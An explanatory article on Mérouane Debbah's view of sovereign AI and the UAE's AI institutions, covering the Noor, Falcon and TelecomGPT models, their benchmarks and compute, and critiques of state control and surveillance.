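# Merouane Debbah on sovereign AI and the UAE's national AI ambitions

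## Debbah's career and Abu Dhabi's research institutions

Mérouane Debbah is a telecommunications and AI researcher at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). From 2021 to 2023 he was chief researcher at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government laboratory, also in Abu Dhabi, that developed the Arabic language model Noor and the better-known Falcon models. He has since commented regularly on sovereign AI, meaning a state's ability to build, run and govern AI systems under its own control and law.

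Speakers differ on how much of this a country must make at home. The difference matters because an AI service depends on several layers, which engineers call the AI stack: chips and data centres, data, models, applications, and the rules that govern them. A state can own some layers and rent others. For instance, it might train its own model on chips in a foreign company's data centre. Compute is the usual word for the processing power needed to train and run a model, and for the chips and data centres that supply it.

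Noor and Falcon are foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. A rough measure of such a model's scale is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and the number of tokens, the pieces of text it learns from. Developers can adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. If the data come from one industry, the result is a vertical model. Developers can also release open weights, which means publishing the parameters so that others can download, run and adapt the model, even if the training data and code stay private. TII's decision to do this for Falcon did much to make the UAE visible in AI. Some observers now describe the Gulf as a possible third pole, a centre of AI power able to act and attract partners independently of the United States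 and China.

### From wireless networks to language models

Debbah spent about two decades on wireless communications before working on national AI projects. According to Khalifa University, he worked at Motorola's laboratory in Saclay, near Paris, from 1999 to 2002, then at a telecommunications research centre in Vienna and, from 2003, at Eurecom, a research institute in the south of France. In 2007 he became a full professor at CentraleSupélec, an engineering school outside Paris, where he also directed a research chair named after the equipment maker Alcatel-Lucent. From 2014 to 2021 he was vice-president of Huawei's research centre in France and ran two of its laboratories, one for mathematics and algorithms and one for mathematics and computing.

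Debbah's move from this work to AI was a smaller change of subject than his job titles suggest. His Khalifa University staff profile, *Merouane Debbah*, lists random matrix theory and learning algorithms as the special focus of his research. Random matrix theory is the study of large tables of random numbers. Such a table can describe the signal paths between a base station with very many antennas and the phones around it, a problem that underlies one of the main 5G technologies. Neural networks also consist largely of large tables of numbers, and some of the same mathematics applies to them.

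Debbah's work in telecommunications also gave him practical reasons to want AI. In 6GWorld's *Making AI Less Artificial*, an interview from his time at TII, he said that engineers don't understand networks well from end to end, so improving one part often harms another. Customers also differ in what bothers them, such as stalling video or poor voice quality, and an operator can tailor the service only by learning from how each one behaves. Debbah saw no way of solving this without AI.

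In the same interview he compared today's internet to shipping raw cacao to Switzerland to be made into chocolate, because users send raw data to a distant cloud for processing. Debbah preferred to send the algorithm to the data, process the data where it is and pass on only the result, to reduce traffic and improve privacy. Neither reason concerned the state, but the argument easily extends to governments, since one that wants its citizens' data to stay in the country needs models it can run there.

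In *From TelecomGPT to sovereign AI*, a December 2025 interview with the Lebanese newspaper Annahar, Debbah himself linked the management of telecoms networks to national control of AI. He presented TelecomGPT, his group's AI model for the telecoms industry, as a way for operators to keep ownership of the intelligence that runs their networks. Every government already regulates telecoms networks, often on security grounds, so plans to run them with AI soon raise the question of who controls it.

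In 2023 Debbah moved into an advisory role at TII and joined Khalifa University to set up its 6G Research Center, which works on the next generation of mobile networks. In Khalifa University's *Beyond the network* (2025), he described working with the Emirati telecoms regulator on a national vision for 6G. In 2026 he became founding senior director of the university's Digital Future Institute, an applied centre for AI and communications technology. He also runs the research and development group of the national 6G committee, according to the university's *Professor Mérouane Debbah Named among 2026 Business Today Middle East AI 50* (2026). Abroad, he has presided over Algeria's scientific council for AI, which issued a national strategy in December 2024, and in 2025 he joined a similar advisory body in Kazakhstan.

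These positions are academic and advisory. Debbah does not sit on the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy, and his account of sovereign AI is his own rather than the government's.

### Who decides, who pays and who sells

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, and two levels of government deal with AI. The federal government appointed Omar Al Olama as minister of state for artificial intelligence in October 2017, the first post of its kind in the world. It also adopted a national strategy to make the country a leader in AI by 2031. Falcon, however, came from the emirate of Abu Dhabi, which has its own institutions and the oil wealth to pay for such projects.

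The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which Abu Dhabi founded in 2020, sets priorities for applied research and funds it. TII, its laboratory, dates from the same year and studies AI, quantum computing, cryptography, robotics and several other subjects. VentureOne, another ATRC body, tries to build businesses on TII's commercially promising results. AI71, a company that ATRC launched in late 2023, sells AI products built on Falcon to companies and public bodies. The Falcon Foundation, announced in 2024 with $300 million, is a non-profit meant to support the open Falcon models and the outside developers who use them.

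The government therefore pays for a model before anyone buys anything. TII can give the parameters away much more easily because it does not have to recover the cost of training from users. AI71 can earn money from services built on a free model, and the foundation can widen the model's use without earning any. The arrangement is vulnerable because it depends on a single patron. If ATRC's priorities change, the future of the models changes too. A pledge of $300 million is also little evidence of how much the foundation has spent or on what.

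Two other Abu Dhabi institutions often appear in the same news stories as TII but are separate from it. G42 is a technology group that builds data centres, sells AI services and invests in other companies. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) trains graduate students and does academic research. The two worked together on Jais, an Arabic model separate from both Noor and Falcon. Some people work across these institutions, and Debbah himself was an adjunct professor at MBZUAI. But Falcon is TII's work and the data centres are G42's, so estimating what "the UAE" controls means adding up the holdings of several organisations with different owners and purposes.

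Leaders of ATRC, G42 and MBZUAI sit on the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council (AIATC), which Abu Dhabi created in January 2024 to make policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the emirate's deputy ruler. In October 2025 the UAE's president, acting as ruler of Abu Dhabi, reconstituted the council, as The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025) reported on the 23rd. All nine existing members stayed and two joined them, according to Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council* (2025). Those who stayed included Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general; Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive; and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the chairman of MBZUAI's trustees. One of the new members, Ahmed Al Kuttab, already sat on ATRC's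 board, although his main post is head of the department in charge of modernising Abu Dhabi's government.

The official announcement, Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*, did not change ATRC's role, and later events suggest that the role continued. At Davos in January 2026, TII and the World Economic Forum announced a joint centre, and Dubai Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute, WEF announce 'Abu Dhabi Centre for Frontier Technologies'* still described TII as ATRC's applied research arm. In July the UAE chose ATRC to represent it at the International Science Council, a world body for scientific organisations, according to Al Ittihad's *Technology Research Council to represent the state at the International Science Council* (2026). ATRC was still meeting in October, when Dubai's crown prince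 attended a meeting, according to Emarat Al Youm's *Hamdan bin Mohammed* (2026).

ATRC ranks below the AIATC on AI, however. Al Bayan's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs meeting of the AI and Advanced Technology Council* (2026) described the AIATC as Abu Dhabi's highest authority for AI projects, investment and research, with the power to set research and development priorities. The agenda of that October meeting included support for open-source models. ATRC therefore chooses and funds its projects within limits that the AIATC can change, and this has probably been true since January 2024, when the AIATC was created with responsibility for research policy.

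### Noor and the first Falcon models

TII began with an Arabic language model, Noor, which it built with the French company LightOn. The Technology Innovation Institute (2022) announced the 10-billion-parameter model on 13 April 2022 and called it the largest Arabic language model to date.

Accounts differ on when Noor was ready. Some give late 2021, and some trace that date to Debbah, but no published statement in which he gives it can be found. Khalifa University's profile of him puts the release in 2022. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*, a 2022 paper by Lakim, Almazrouei, Debbah and two colleagues, is broadly consistent with that, since it still called Noor "an ongoing project". Work on the model may well have been under way in 2021, but the documented date for its public launch is April 2022.

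*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that TII started developing Falcon's training software and data tools in August 2022 and began training in December. TII presented Falcon 40B, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, in March 2023 and released its weights in May. Falcon 180B came out in September 2023, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and with eighteen times as many parameters as Noor had seventeen months earlier. TII also made a 7-billion-parameter version that could run on an ordinary laptop.

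In late 2023, the team ranked Falcon 180B among the three best language models in the world, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 Large. This was the developers' own judgement, and they acknowledged that models are hard to compare fairly because every laboratory tests in its own way. Still, a three-year-old government institute had published a model that it could plausibly compare with Google's best.

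Unlike Noor, the Falcon models that established Abu Dhabi's reputation in AI were poorly suited to Arabic, the UAE's official language. Almazrouei and colleagues trained Falcon mostly on English text from the web and warned that it was unlikely to work well outside English and other European languages written in Latin script.

They are also somewhat at odds with Debbah's own remarks. He had complained to 6GWorld that AI needs a billion pictures to recognise a cat when a child does not, and that recent progress owed more to computing power than to new ideas. Falcon's designers drew the opposite lesson, that the methods that make best use of more computing power win in the end, and they built the models around scale. Falcon did learn without people having to label the data first, as Debbah had asked, by predicting the next word in ordinary text.

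### Who deserves the credit for Falcon

Different sources associate Falcon with Debbah, Ebtesam Almazrouei, Hakim Hacid or Faisal Al Bannai. When Khalifa University announced an award for Debbah, one of its professors, in July 2026, it credited him with "leading the development" of Noor and "driving the creation" of Falcon. This wording is generous, as one would expect from a university celebrating its own professor, so the paper on the models is better evidence.

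The paper lists its fourteen authors, including Debbah, alphabetically, so Almazrouei's first place doesn't indicate who did the most work. An appendix shows who worked on each task. Baptiste Pannier, Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow carried out the main training, and Guilherme Penedo and others prepared the web data. Debbah appears only under "Leadership", with Launay and Almazrouei. Launay also contributed to much of the engineering, research and writing, and Almazrouei to the writing.

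Debbah can fairly be described as one of three people who led the Falcon project, but not as its builder or sole leader. The appendix does not define leadership, which could have included scientific direction, hiring, or persuading ATRC to fund the work. Any of these would fit his job as chief researcher. The credit covers only the 7B, 40B and 180B models, since the paper appeared in November 2023, the year he moved to Khalifa University.

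Noor was also a shared effort in which Debbah was a senior figure. GDN Online, a Bahraini news site, published launch statements from both Almazrouei, as director of the TII unit responsible for AI, and Debbah, as chief researcher.

Neither Hacid nor Al Bannai is an author of the Falcon paper. Hacid later headed AI research at TII and spoke for the institute when it released newer versions of Falcon. Al Bannai ran the council that paid for the work.

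## What Debbah means by sovereign AI

Debbah gave his clearest account of sovereign AI in the December 2025 interview with Annahar. He said sovereignty means keeping end-to-end control of the AI stack and doesn't require isolation. According to the article, this involves training models on local data from the relevant field, hosting them on national infrastructure, making them transparent and open to audit, and fitting them to the country's own laws and culture. This list is the newspaper's summary rather than a direct quotation, so little can be concluded from its exact wording.

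Debbah's stack for sovereign AI runs from data and training to deployment and governance. It leaves out chips, where engineers usually begin. No Gulf state makes advanced AI chips, and few other countries do, so a definition that included them would leave almost no country sovereign. Leaving them out makes Debbah's version achievable, but the control it describes isn't really end to end.

### The four requirements in practice

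Local data can be hard to get, even for a rich state. In October 2025 Debbah told the podcast Convo AI World that most text on the internet is in English, partly because going online costs money in many countries. Speech data is scarcer because somebody has to record it. Arabic also has many dialects, with little data for each. Debbah compared the UAE's problem to that of India, which he thought was late to build its own models because too little of its material was digital. A telecoms model would also need network logs and customers' complaints, which operators hold and cannot simply publish.

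Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. TelecomGPT-R1, the latest telecoms model from Debbah's group, fits on a single high-end graphics chip, according to its developers on Hugging Face's *TelecomGPT-R1* page. An operator could therefore run it in its own building. But a server's location doesn't determine who controls it, since a foreign company may own the data centre or supply the software that runs it.

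Open weights give an auditor only the model's parameters. An audit would also require a record of the training data, logs of what the model did in use and permission to publish the findings.

Somebody has to check that the model behaves acceptably with respect to law and culture, and Debbah thinks the usual tests are poor at this. He said in the podcast that they resemble university exams, while people mostly use ChatGPT for tasks such as making an email sound more professional. Judging those tasks takes human evaluators, and for a voice model they must come from the country concerned, which is expensive.

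### Related ideas

Debbah's definition goes beyond data localisation, which only requires companies to keep certain data inside a country's borders. A government could enforce such a rule strictly and still depend on a foreign model running on local servers.

It also requires more than a "sovereign cloud", in which a technology company offers its usual cloud services from local data centres under local rules. G42 and Microsoft announced one for the UAE in 2023, as Islam Al Khatib notes in *Beyond Techwashing*, a 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York. Such a cloud might meet the hosting requirement, but it wouldn't reveal a model's training data to the government or allow anyone to inspect the model. American law can also compel American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad.

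Debbah's idea of sovereignty stops well short of full self-sufficiency, which would require a country to make everything itself, including the chips. He rules that out when he says that sovereignty is not isolation.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, popularized a looser version of the idea. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, he argued that every country should own the production of its own intelligence, because its data hold its culture and history. He urged governments to build the infrastructure for this, which usually means buying Nvidia's chips. Debbah, who does not sell chips, shares Huang's cultural premise. He mainly adds that someone must be able to audit the resulting AI.

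### The cultural argument

Debbah says people often ask him why the region needs its own models when an Arabic speaker can translate a question into English, give it to ChatGPT and translate the answer back. He says the user is in effect getting "an English guy speaking in Arabic", though he agrees that the method works and that the translation is good.

Debbah argues that a model absorbs the references and habits of its training data, most of which is in English. Translation changes the words but not the references. A report may still cite Mark Twain, who has no connection with Debbah's culture, and a picture of a wedding will probably include a church. He concludes that a region needs models trained on its own data.

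Some evidence supports the premises. AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put survey questions to several models and compared the answers with those of people in Egypt and the United States. The models matched a culture better when the questions were in its main language, and when the training data had a suitable mix of languages. The result on training data supports Debbah. The result on the language of the question partly supports him, but it also suggests that users can avoid part of the problem by writing in Arabic. Leading models now accept Arabic directly, so the double translation that Debbah criticises is no longer the main alternative to a regional model.

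His conclusion is harder to defend. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2024) tested sixteen models in Arabic and found stereotypes and a poor grasp of Arab settings. Their examples of answers better suited to Western than Arab culture came from both GPT-4 and Jais, Abu Dhabi's own Arabic model. They also examined six collections of Arabic training text and warned that common sources such as Wikipedia may be a poor basis for a culturally aware model. Much Arabic text is about Western subjects, so training on more Arabic won't necessarily teach a model more about Arab life, and developers would have to choose the text with care.

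They would also have to decide whose culture a model should reflect. Many Arab Christians marry in churches, and most residents of the UAE are foreigners. Arabic speakers also differ in dialect, which *Large Language Models and Arabic Content* (2025), a review of research, lists among the main difficulties for language models. A single regional model could favour one group's habits much as ChatGPT favours American ones.

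The two 2024 studies are good evidence that the problem was real, but they tested models that are now old. The leading models have improved greatly since, so the studies can't show how large the problem is today. Users and developers can also address some of it for less than the cost of a new model. A user can ask for a Muslim wedding in Abu Dhabi, and a developer can change what a model shows by default.

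### From foundation models to verticals

In the same podcast, Debbah said that after Noor and Falcon he came to think the value of AI lies less in foundation models than in practical uses in specific industries. (He dated Noor's release to the end of 2021.) He told Annahar that in telecoms, defence and health care, trust and explainability increasingly matter more than performance. A smaller local model might therefore compete in these industries even if the public prefers ChatGPT.

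Debbah also said that because dialect data is scarce, developers should fine-tune an existing foundation model rather than build one in Arabic.

This is sensible engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with his cultural argument. Fine-tuning uses far less data than the original training. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, for example, nearly 9,000 times as much text as Debbah's group collected for its first telecoms model. If a model's culture comes from its training data, most of a fine-tuned model's culture should still come from the company that trained the original. A little well-chosen data could still change a model's behaviour a lot, and Debbah's work shows this for telecoms, but he offers no comparable evidence for culture.

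A state that fine-tunes a foreign open model would meet most of Debbah's list but not the broader definition that the list is meant to explain. It could use local data, run the model on its own machines and adapt it to local law. It would have more trouble with auditability, because companies that release open weights seldom publish all the training data. And it could hardly claim end-to-end control when most of the training had happened abroad.

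A foreign developer can't easily take back a model that a country has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones. The field moves so fast that the old model would soon fall behind.

### TelecomGPT

Debbah's telecoms models are the obvious test. *TelecomGPT* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), on which Debbah is the last author, describes the first of them, which the team made at TII and Khalifa University. They considered training a model from scratch too expensive, so they adapted small open models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The best result came from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

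The team gathered about 1.7 billion tokens of telecoms text, over half of it from research papers and the rest mainly from patents, computer code and technical standards. They didn't use this collection to give Llama 3 extra general training, partly because Meta might already have used the same public documents and partly because they lacked the hardware. Instead, they fine-tuned it on sample tasks with answers, many of which OpenAI's models had written. This took about an hour and a half on one Amazon cloud machine. They then trained the model in a last round to prefer short, accurate answers.

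The results were good but uneven. On TeleQnA, a multiple-choice test of telecoms knowledge that Debbah helped to create, the finished model scored 70.6%, compared with 64.8% for Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 and 75% for GPT-4. The team also tested whether models could identify which standards working group had produced a given passage. On that test, a version of the model from before the last round of training scored 75% and GPT-4o scored 39%.

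In a third test, models had to restore missing equations from research papers. Zou and colleagues' model and GPT-4 had almost identical average scores, at 49.45 and 49.38, although the researchers write that theirs significantly outperformed GPT-4. Their model did come very close to the right equation more often, in 9.5% of cases against 3.8%.

This supports Debbah's view of verticals fairly well, since a small model became competitive in a narrow field at very little cost. It supports sovereignty less, because the original model, the cloud machines and the AI that wrote many of the examples were all American. The training data don't quite fit the definition either. Annahar describes TelecomGPT as trained on private telecoms data in several languages, including Arabic, while Zou and colleagues list public documents. The newspaper may have meant the later Arabic version.

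The hosting was not national either. The GSMA (2025), the mobile operators' association, announced that it would release TelecomGPT with Khalifa University and that the chat service would run on LightOn, the French company that had worked on Noor.

### TelecomGPT-Arabic

The Arabic version fits the cultural argument most closely, because customers complain in their own dialect, whereas the technical standards for mobile networks are in English everywhere. Khalifa University (2025) launched it in August 2025 with the Emirati operator du, Nokia, Microsoft and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. The university called it a "sovereign" assistant, developed and trained in the region, and Debbah called it "a foundational step toward building sovereign AI capabilities in the region".

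The university presented the model as a service for Arabic speakers around the world. The operator, du (2025), said more modestly that the model would first help its staff deal with complaints and faulty devices, and might later serve customers directly.

Neither announcement names the original model, describes the training data or gives any test results. They also don't explain what Microsoft and Nokia contributed, which might have been anything from advice to the cloud the model runs on. Khalifa University demonstrated the model in Geneva in July 2026, so it exists. But outsiders can't tell whether it is sovereign in Debbah's sense, which is a failing by his own standard of transparency.

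### TelecomGPT-R1 and the GSMA benchmarks

Debbah's group has been much more open about TelecomGPT-R1, which it released in June 2026. The model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) state plainly in *TelecomGPT-R1*. Khalifa University's own download page (KU Research Institute for Digital Future, *TelecomGPT-R1*) also carries a Qwen3.5 label, although the university said that the model "was built from the ground up" for telecoms (Khalifa University, 2026).

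Wang and colleagues first trained Qwen on about 92,000 worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and a program rewards good answers. Other AI models wrote the reasoning in the worked examples, but on questions about standards, models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced a valid explanation only about half the time, even when given the correct answer. The researchers identified and supplied the missing facts, and then obtained a valid explanation for every question. The researchers' knowledge of telecoms was therefore a real local contribution, even though the base model was Chinese.

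When the university announced the model, it mainly cited the model's score on the GSMA's benchmarks. The association launched these in Barcelona in March 2025, and they now consist of seven tests with nearly 17,000 questions, according to their Hugging Face page. They cover telecoms knowledge, mathematics, standards, computer code, tables and network faults. Khalifa University was among the research partners, so it helped develop the tests on which its model later came first. Debbah defended the project in the podcast, arguing that public rankings push developers to improve.

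TelecomGPT-R1 averaged 89.6%, compared with 64.2% for the Qwen model it is built on, 86.0% for a model from the American operator AT&T and 71.9% for GPT-5. But Wang and colleagues used an easier version of one test for their own model, giving it the table that each question was about. On the other six tests, TelecomGPT-R1 and AT&T's model are level, averaging 89.9% and 90.0%. TelecomGPT-R1 still makes an impressive improvement over Qwen on those six, of about 29 points.

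Wang and colleagues' model may not have kept first place. Louis Powell of the GSMA ranks a newer AT&T model, OTel 2.0, first in *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live*. His article is undated, but it is probably later than Wang and colleagues' paper, which compares their model only with a smaller AT&T one. AT&T adapted OTel 2.0 from Gemma 4, an open Google model. So even one of the world's largest operators prefers fine-tuning to starting from scratch, although AT&T and Google are at least under the same government.

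| | TelecomGPT (2024) | TelecomGPT-Arabic (2025) | TelecomGPT-R1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Llama 3, from Meta (US) | Not stated at launch | Qwen3.5, from Alibaba (China) |
| Training hardware | Amazon's cloud | Not stated at launch | Eight Nvidia H200 chips |
| Training material | Sample tasks from public documents, many written by OpenAI's models | Not stated at launch | Public telecoms material, with reasoning written by other AI models |
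| Partners | TII and Khalifa University | Khalifa University, du, Nokia, Microsoft, ITU | Khalifa University, with researchers at Zhejiang University and the University of Michigan |
| Hosting | Chat service on LightOn (France) | Not stated at launch | Anyone can download and run it |

Of the three, TelecomGPT-R1 comes closest to Debbah's definition. An operator can run it privately, train it further on confidential data and keep it whatever Alibaba does next. It is harder to audit. The developers' description gives 158,915 training examples, but the later paper gives 104,880. Wang and colleagues say they are releasing the model, code and training recipe, but they don't list the examples. Nobody in Abu Dhabi can fully check what Qwen had learned before the developers adapted it.

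### Who controls a sovereign system

Even if the UAE met all four requirements, its government and the companies close to it would hold control, and the public might have no say. Al Khatib objects on this basis, regarding Emirati AI policy as part of a security regime and pointing out that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is also the national security adviser. The essay cites the UAE's purchase of the Israeli spyware Pegasus, the suspicion that an app linked to G42 spied on its users, and limits on trade unions, the press and free speech. Al Khatib considers the openness of Falcon and Jais largely a marketing device, noting that the licence for Falcon 180B restricted companies' ability to sell access to the model.

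The essay has some errors. It credits G42 with Falcon, which TII built, and so makes the sector look more like one company's monopoly than it is. Pegasus is software for breaking into phones, not an AI model, so buying it is evidence of how the state treats surveillance in general, but little evidence of how it uses AI. Correcting these errors doesn't remove the objection, though, because leaders of both G42 and ATRC sit on Abu Dhabi's AI council under Sheikh Tahnoon.

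Debbah's auditability requirement could be part of an answer, depending on who does the auditing. In his telecoms work, the operators do it. According to the description of TelecomGPT-R1, they can check the model "line-by-line" against industry standards. That would help du find a technical fault, but it wouldn't show du's customers whether a security agency was reading their messages. Al Khatib also cites an Emirati law against passing government information to any organisation without a licence, which could stop an independent auditor from publishing their findings.

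The government's 2024 national AI charter endorses privacy, transparency and human oversight, but it is a statement of principles, not a law. The 2021 federal data protection law is binding and gives people rights over their personal data. However, it exempts government bodies and the data that security agencies hold, which are the cases that most concern Al Khatib. Debbah's requirement that AI should fit local law could add to the problem, because a model that complied with Emirati law would have to follow its limits on speech.

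Debbah doesn't discuss surveillance or catastrophic AI risk in either the Annahar interview or the podcast. He told Annahar that developers must solve governance problems before AI agents can spread widely, but the article gives no details. After a UN summit on AI in July 2026, he said that research in the UAE was contributing to "responsible AI", according to Khalifa University (2026), but he didn't explain what that would require. In these statements he treats sovereignty mainly as a matter between a country and its foreign suppliers, and doesn't say what its residents should be able to demand of the state.

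## How much of its models, compute and talent the UAE controls

The UAE depends on foreign suppliers much more for some parts of AI than for others. It has a firm hold on its models and a weaker one on its computing power, while its hold on researchers is the hardest to judge. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. On that definition, who made a model or a chip matters less than whether someone abroad could withdraw it and what the country would use instead.

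### What made the first Falcon models strong

Falcon owed much of its early success to its training text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) showed that web pages alone could be enough to train a good model if developers cleaned them thoroughly. Most developers at the time believed that a good model also needed books, technical papers and other hand-picked sources, which take a lot of work to prepare and soon run out.

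The team started with Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web. They blocked 4.6 million sites, most of them adult or fraudulent, extracted the main text of each remaining page and dropped everything that wasn't in English. Simple rules then removed spam, repeated lines and stray navigation buttons. Finally, the team deleted near-copies of whole pages and any passages that appeared word for word elsewhere, because a model trained repeatedly on the same text tends to memorise it. These steps removed nearly 90% of the archive but left about five trillion tokens. Small models trained on this text did clearly better than models trained with the same amount of computing on the Pile, a well-known hand-picked collection.

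TII did not develop this method alone. Five of the nine authors listed their affiliation as LightOn, the French company that had worked on Noor. The news site Worldcrunch describes Falcon as designed entirely in the UAE, which is hard to reconcile with those affiliations. The team also published the method and 600 billion tokens of the data, so the advantage was bound to be temporary.

Falcon 40B narrowly beat Meta's LLaMA to first place in Hugging Face's 2023 ranking of open models, according to *Falcon Ascends*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. TII first asked for a 10% fee from anyone whose commercial use of the model earned more than $1 million, but it soon dropped the fee and adopted Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows free commercial use. TII can't revoke that licence for people who keep to its terms. TII gave up income and some control over users, but the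 UAE lost nothing it needed, since it still has the model and no foreign government can take it away.

Later versions have been less open. Falcon 180B came with a more restrictive licence, and so did Falcon-H1, which TII released in May 2025. OSAI Index's *Falcon*, a September 2025 assessment by a Dutch-funded project that checks how open AI models are, found that anyone could download Falcon-H1's parameters, but that TII had released only a small sample of the training data and no training code. This keeps more of the knowledge of how to build the model in Abu Dhabi, but it doesn't meet Debbah's requirement that a sovereign model be open to audit.

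### Emirati models in 2026

Falcon-H1 combines the transformer, the standard design for language models, with Mamba, a newer design that handles very long texts with less computing power. In January 2026 TII added Falcon-H1R 7B, a small model for reasoning problems, and Falcon-H1 Arabic, whose largest version has 34 billion parameters. The Arabic model corrects the main weakness of the first Falcons. Hacid says in *Falcon-H1 Arabic* that the model's training data covered Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi dialects as well as formal Arabic, and that it can process hundreds of pages at once.

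TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) reports that the 34-billion-parameter version of Falcon scored 75.36% on a public ranking of Arabic models, ahead of Meta's Llama-3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. That is impressive for a model half their size, but both rivals date from 2024, and Alibaba has since released Qwen3.5. The result shows that TII can build an efficient Arabic model, though the leading American and Chinese models of late 2026 are far more capable in general use.

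Hacid argues that efficiency is central to sovereign AI, because a government can run a small model on modest equipment and keep control of its data. This approach makes sense for a ministry that wants to search its own files, but is less useful to a country that wants the strongest available AI for scientific research or cyber defence.

The UAE's other main models come from MBZUAI and its partners. The university built the first K2 Think, a reasoning model, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but used its own base model for K2 Think V2. DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) quotes unnamed researchers who found Jais's results "surprisingly poor", and reports that independent researchers thought K2 Think's performance was overstated. The article doesn't specify the version of Jais, and the complaint about K2 Think concerned the model launched in September 2025, so neither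 criticism is strong evidence about Jais 2 or K2 Think V2.

### First place in the Counterpoint index

In July 2026, Falcon-H1 came first in a worldwide index of sovereign language models from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm. According to the firm's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026), the index uses 19 variables to assess who owns a model, whether its developers built it from scratch, how well it serves local languages and how widely people use it. It does not rank models by ability. The United States and China appear only as reference points, so Falcon-H1 was not ranked against the strongest models.

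The index covered more than 80 countries and 170 models, and Falcon-H1 led in all four areas, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. Jais 2, K2 Think V2 and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM also ranked near the top. The result is good evidence that Falcon is its country's own work in a way that many national models are not, since developers had adapted 56% of the models in the index from existing open ones.

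The scoring also suits Abu Dhabi. It treats government ownership as a strength, whereas South Korea and Japan rely mainly on private companies with state support, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index* notes. Falcon gained credit for wide use partly because it is built into TAMM, Abu Dhabi's app for government services. Because the government owns both the model and the app, this shows that the state can deploy Falcon but not that people would choose it.

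### Why few people choose Falcon

Debbah told Annahar that the obstacles to wider use of Falcon and Jais are largely structural rather than technical. He blamed the inertia of existing ecosystems, a lack of tools for developers and a lingering bias towards global brands. The obvious alternative explanation is that people prefer ChatGPT and Gemini because they work better.

Debbah is probably at least partly right about the general public. Most everyday tasks don't need the best model, and people are likely to use whichever chatbot is already on their phone. Companies also build their software around one supplier's service and are slow to switch.

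His explanation works less well for developers. A bias towards famous brands should have hurt TII most in 2023, when it had almost no reputation in AI. Yet developers noticed Falcon "by more or less the next day", Philipp Schmid of Hugging Face told Billy Perrigo of TIME (2024). They quickly took TII seriously when its model led the rankings. A lack of tools can't be the whole explanation either, because Amazon was offering several Falcon models to its cloud customers by May 2025.

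Debbah's own group also built its telecoms models on Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 rather than on Falcon, which weakens his argument. Better tools for Llama and Qwen may have influenced the choice, but a team that knew Falcon so well is unlikely to have been swayed by brand. The simplest explanation is that the foreign models were better starting points. If so, more marketing and better tools would win Falcon some users, but TII would also need a stronger model.

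### Where the computing power comes from

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each training token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. Falcon 40B has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 40 billion × 1 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²³, operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
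|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 40B (2023) | 40 billion | 1 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

These estimates are within about 1% of the totals that Almazrouei and colleagues published for the two Falcon models. Falcon 40B took a quarter less computing than GPT-3 had three years earlier, and Falcon 180B took twelve times as much as GPT-3. But the following year Meta used roughly ten times as much computing for its largest Llama model as Falcon 180B had taken. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 130 times the figure for Falcon 180B. TII's recent emphasis on small, efficient models may partly reflect how expensive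 it has become to compete on scale.

TII trained the first Falcon models on chips rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), using 384 Nvidia A100s for Falcon 40B and up to 4,096 for Falcon 180B. Almazrouei and colleagues say they chose the cloud because it was cheaper than a dedicated supercomputer. The connections between Amazon's chips were slower than in the best systems, so the team wrote its own training software to compensate. AWS experts also helped the institute use the cloud, TII's chief innovation officer, Chaouki Kasmi, said, according to Arabian Business' *UAE's AI ambitions flourish through AWS partnership, says TII innovation chief*. Amazon (2025) still advertised the Falcon models as "trained on AWS infrastructure".

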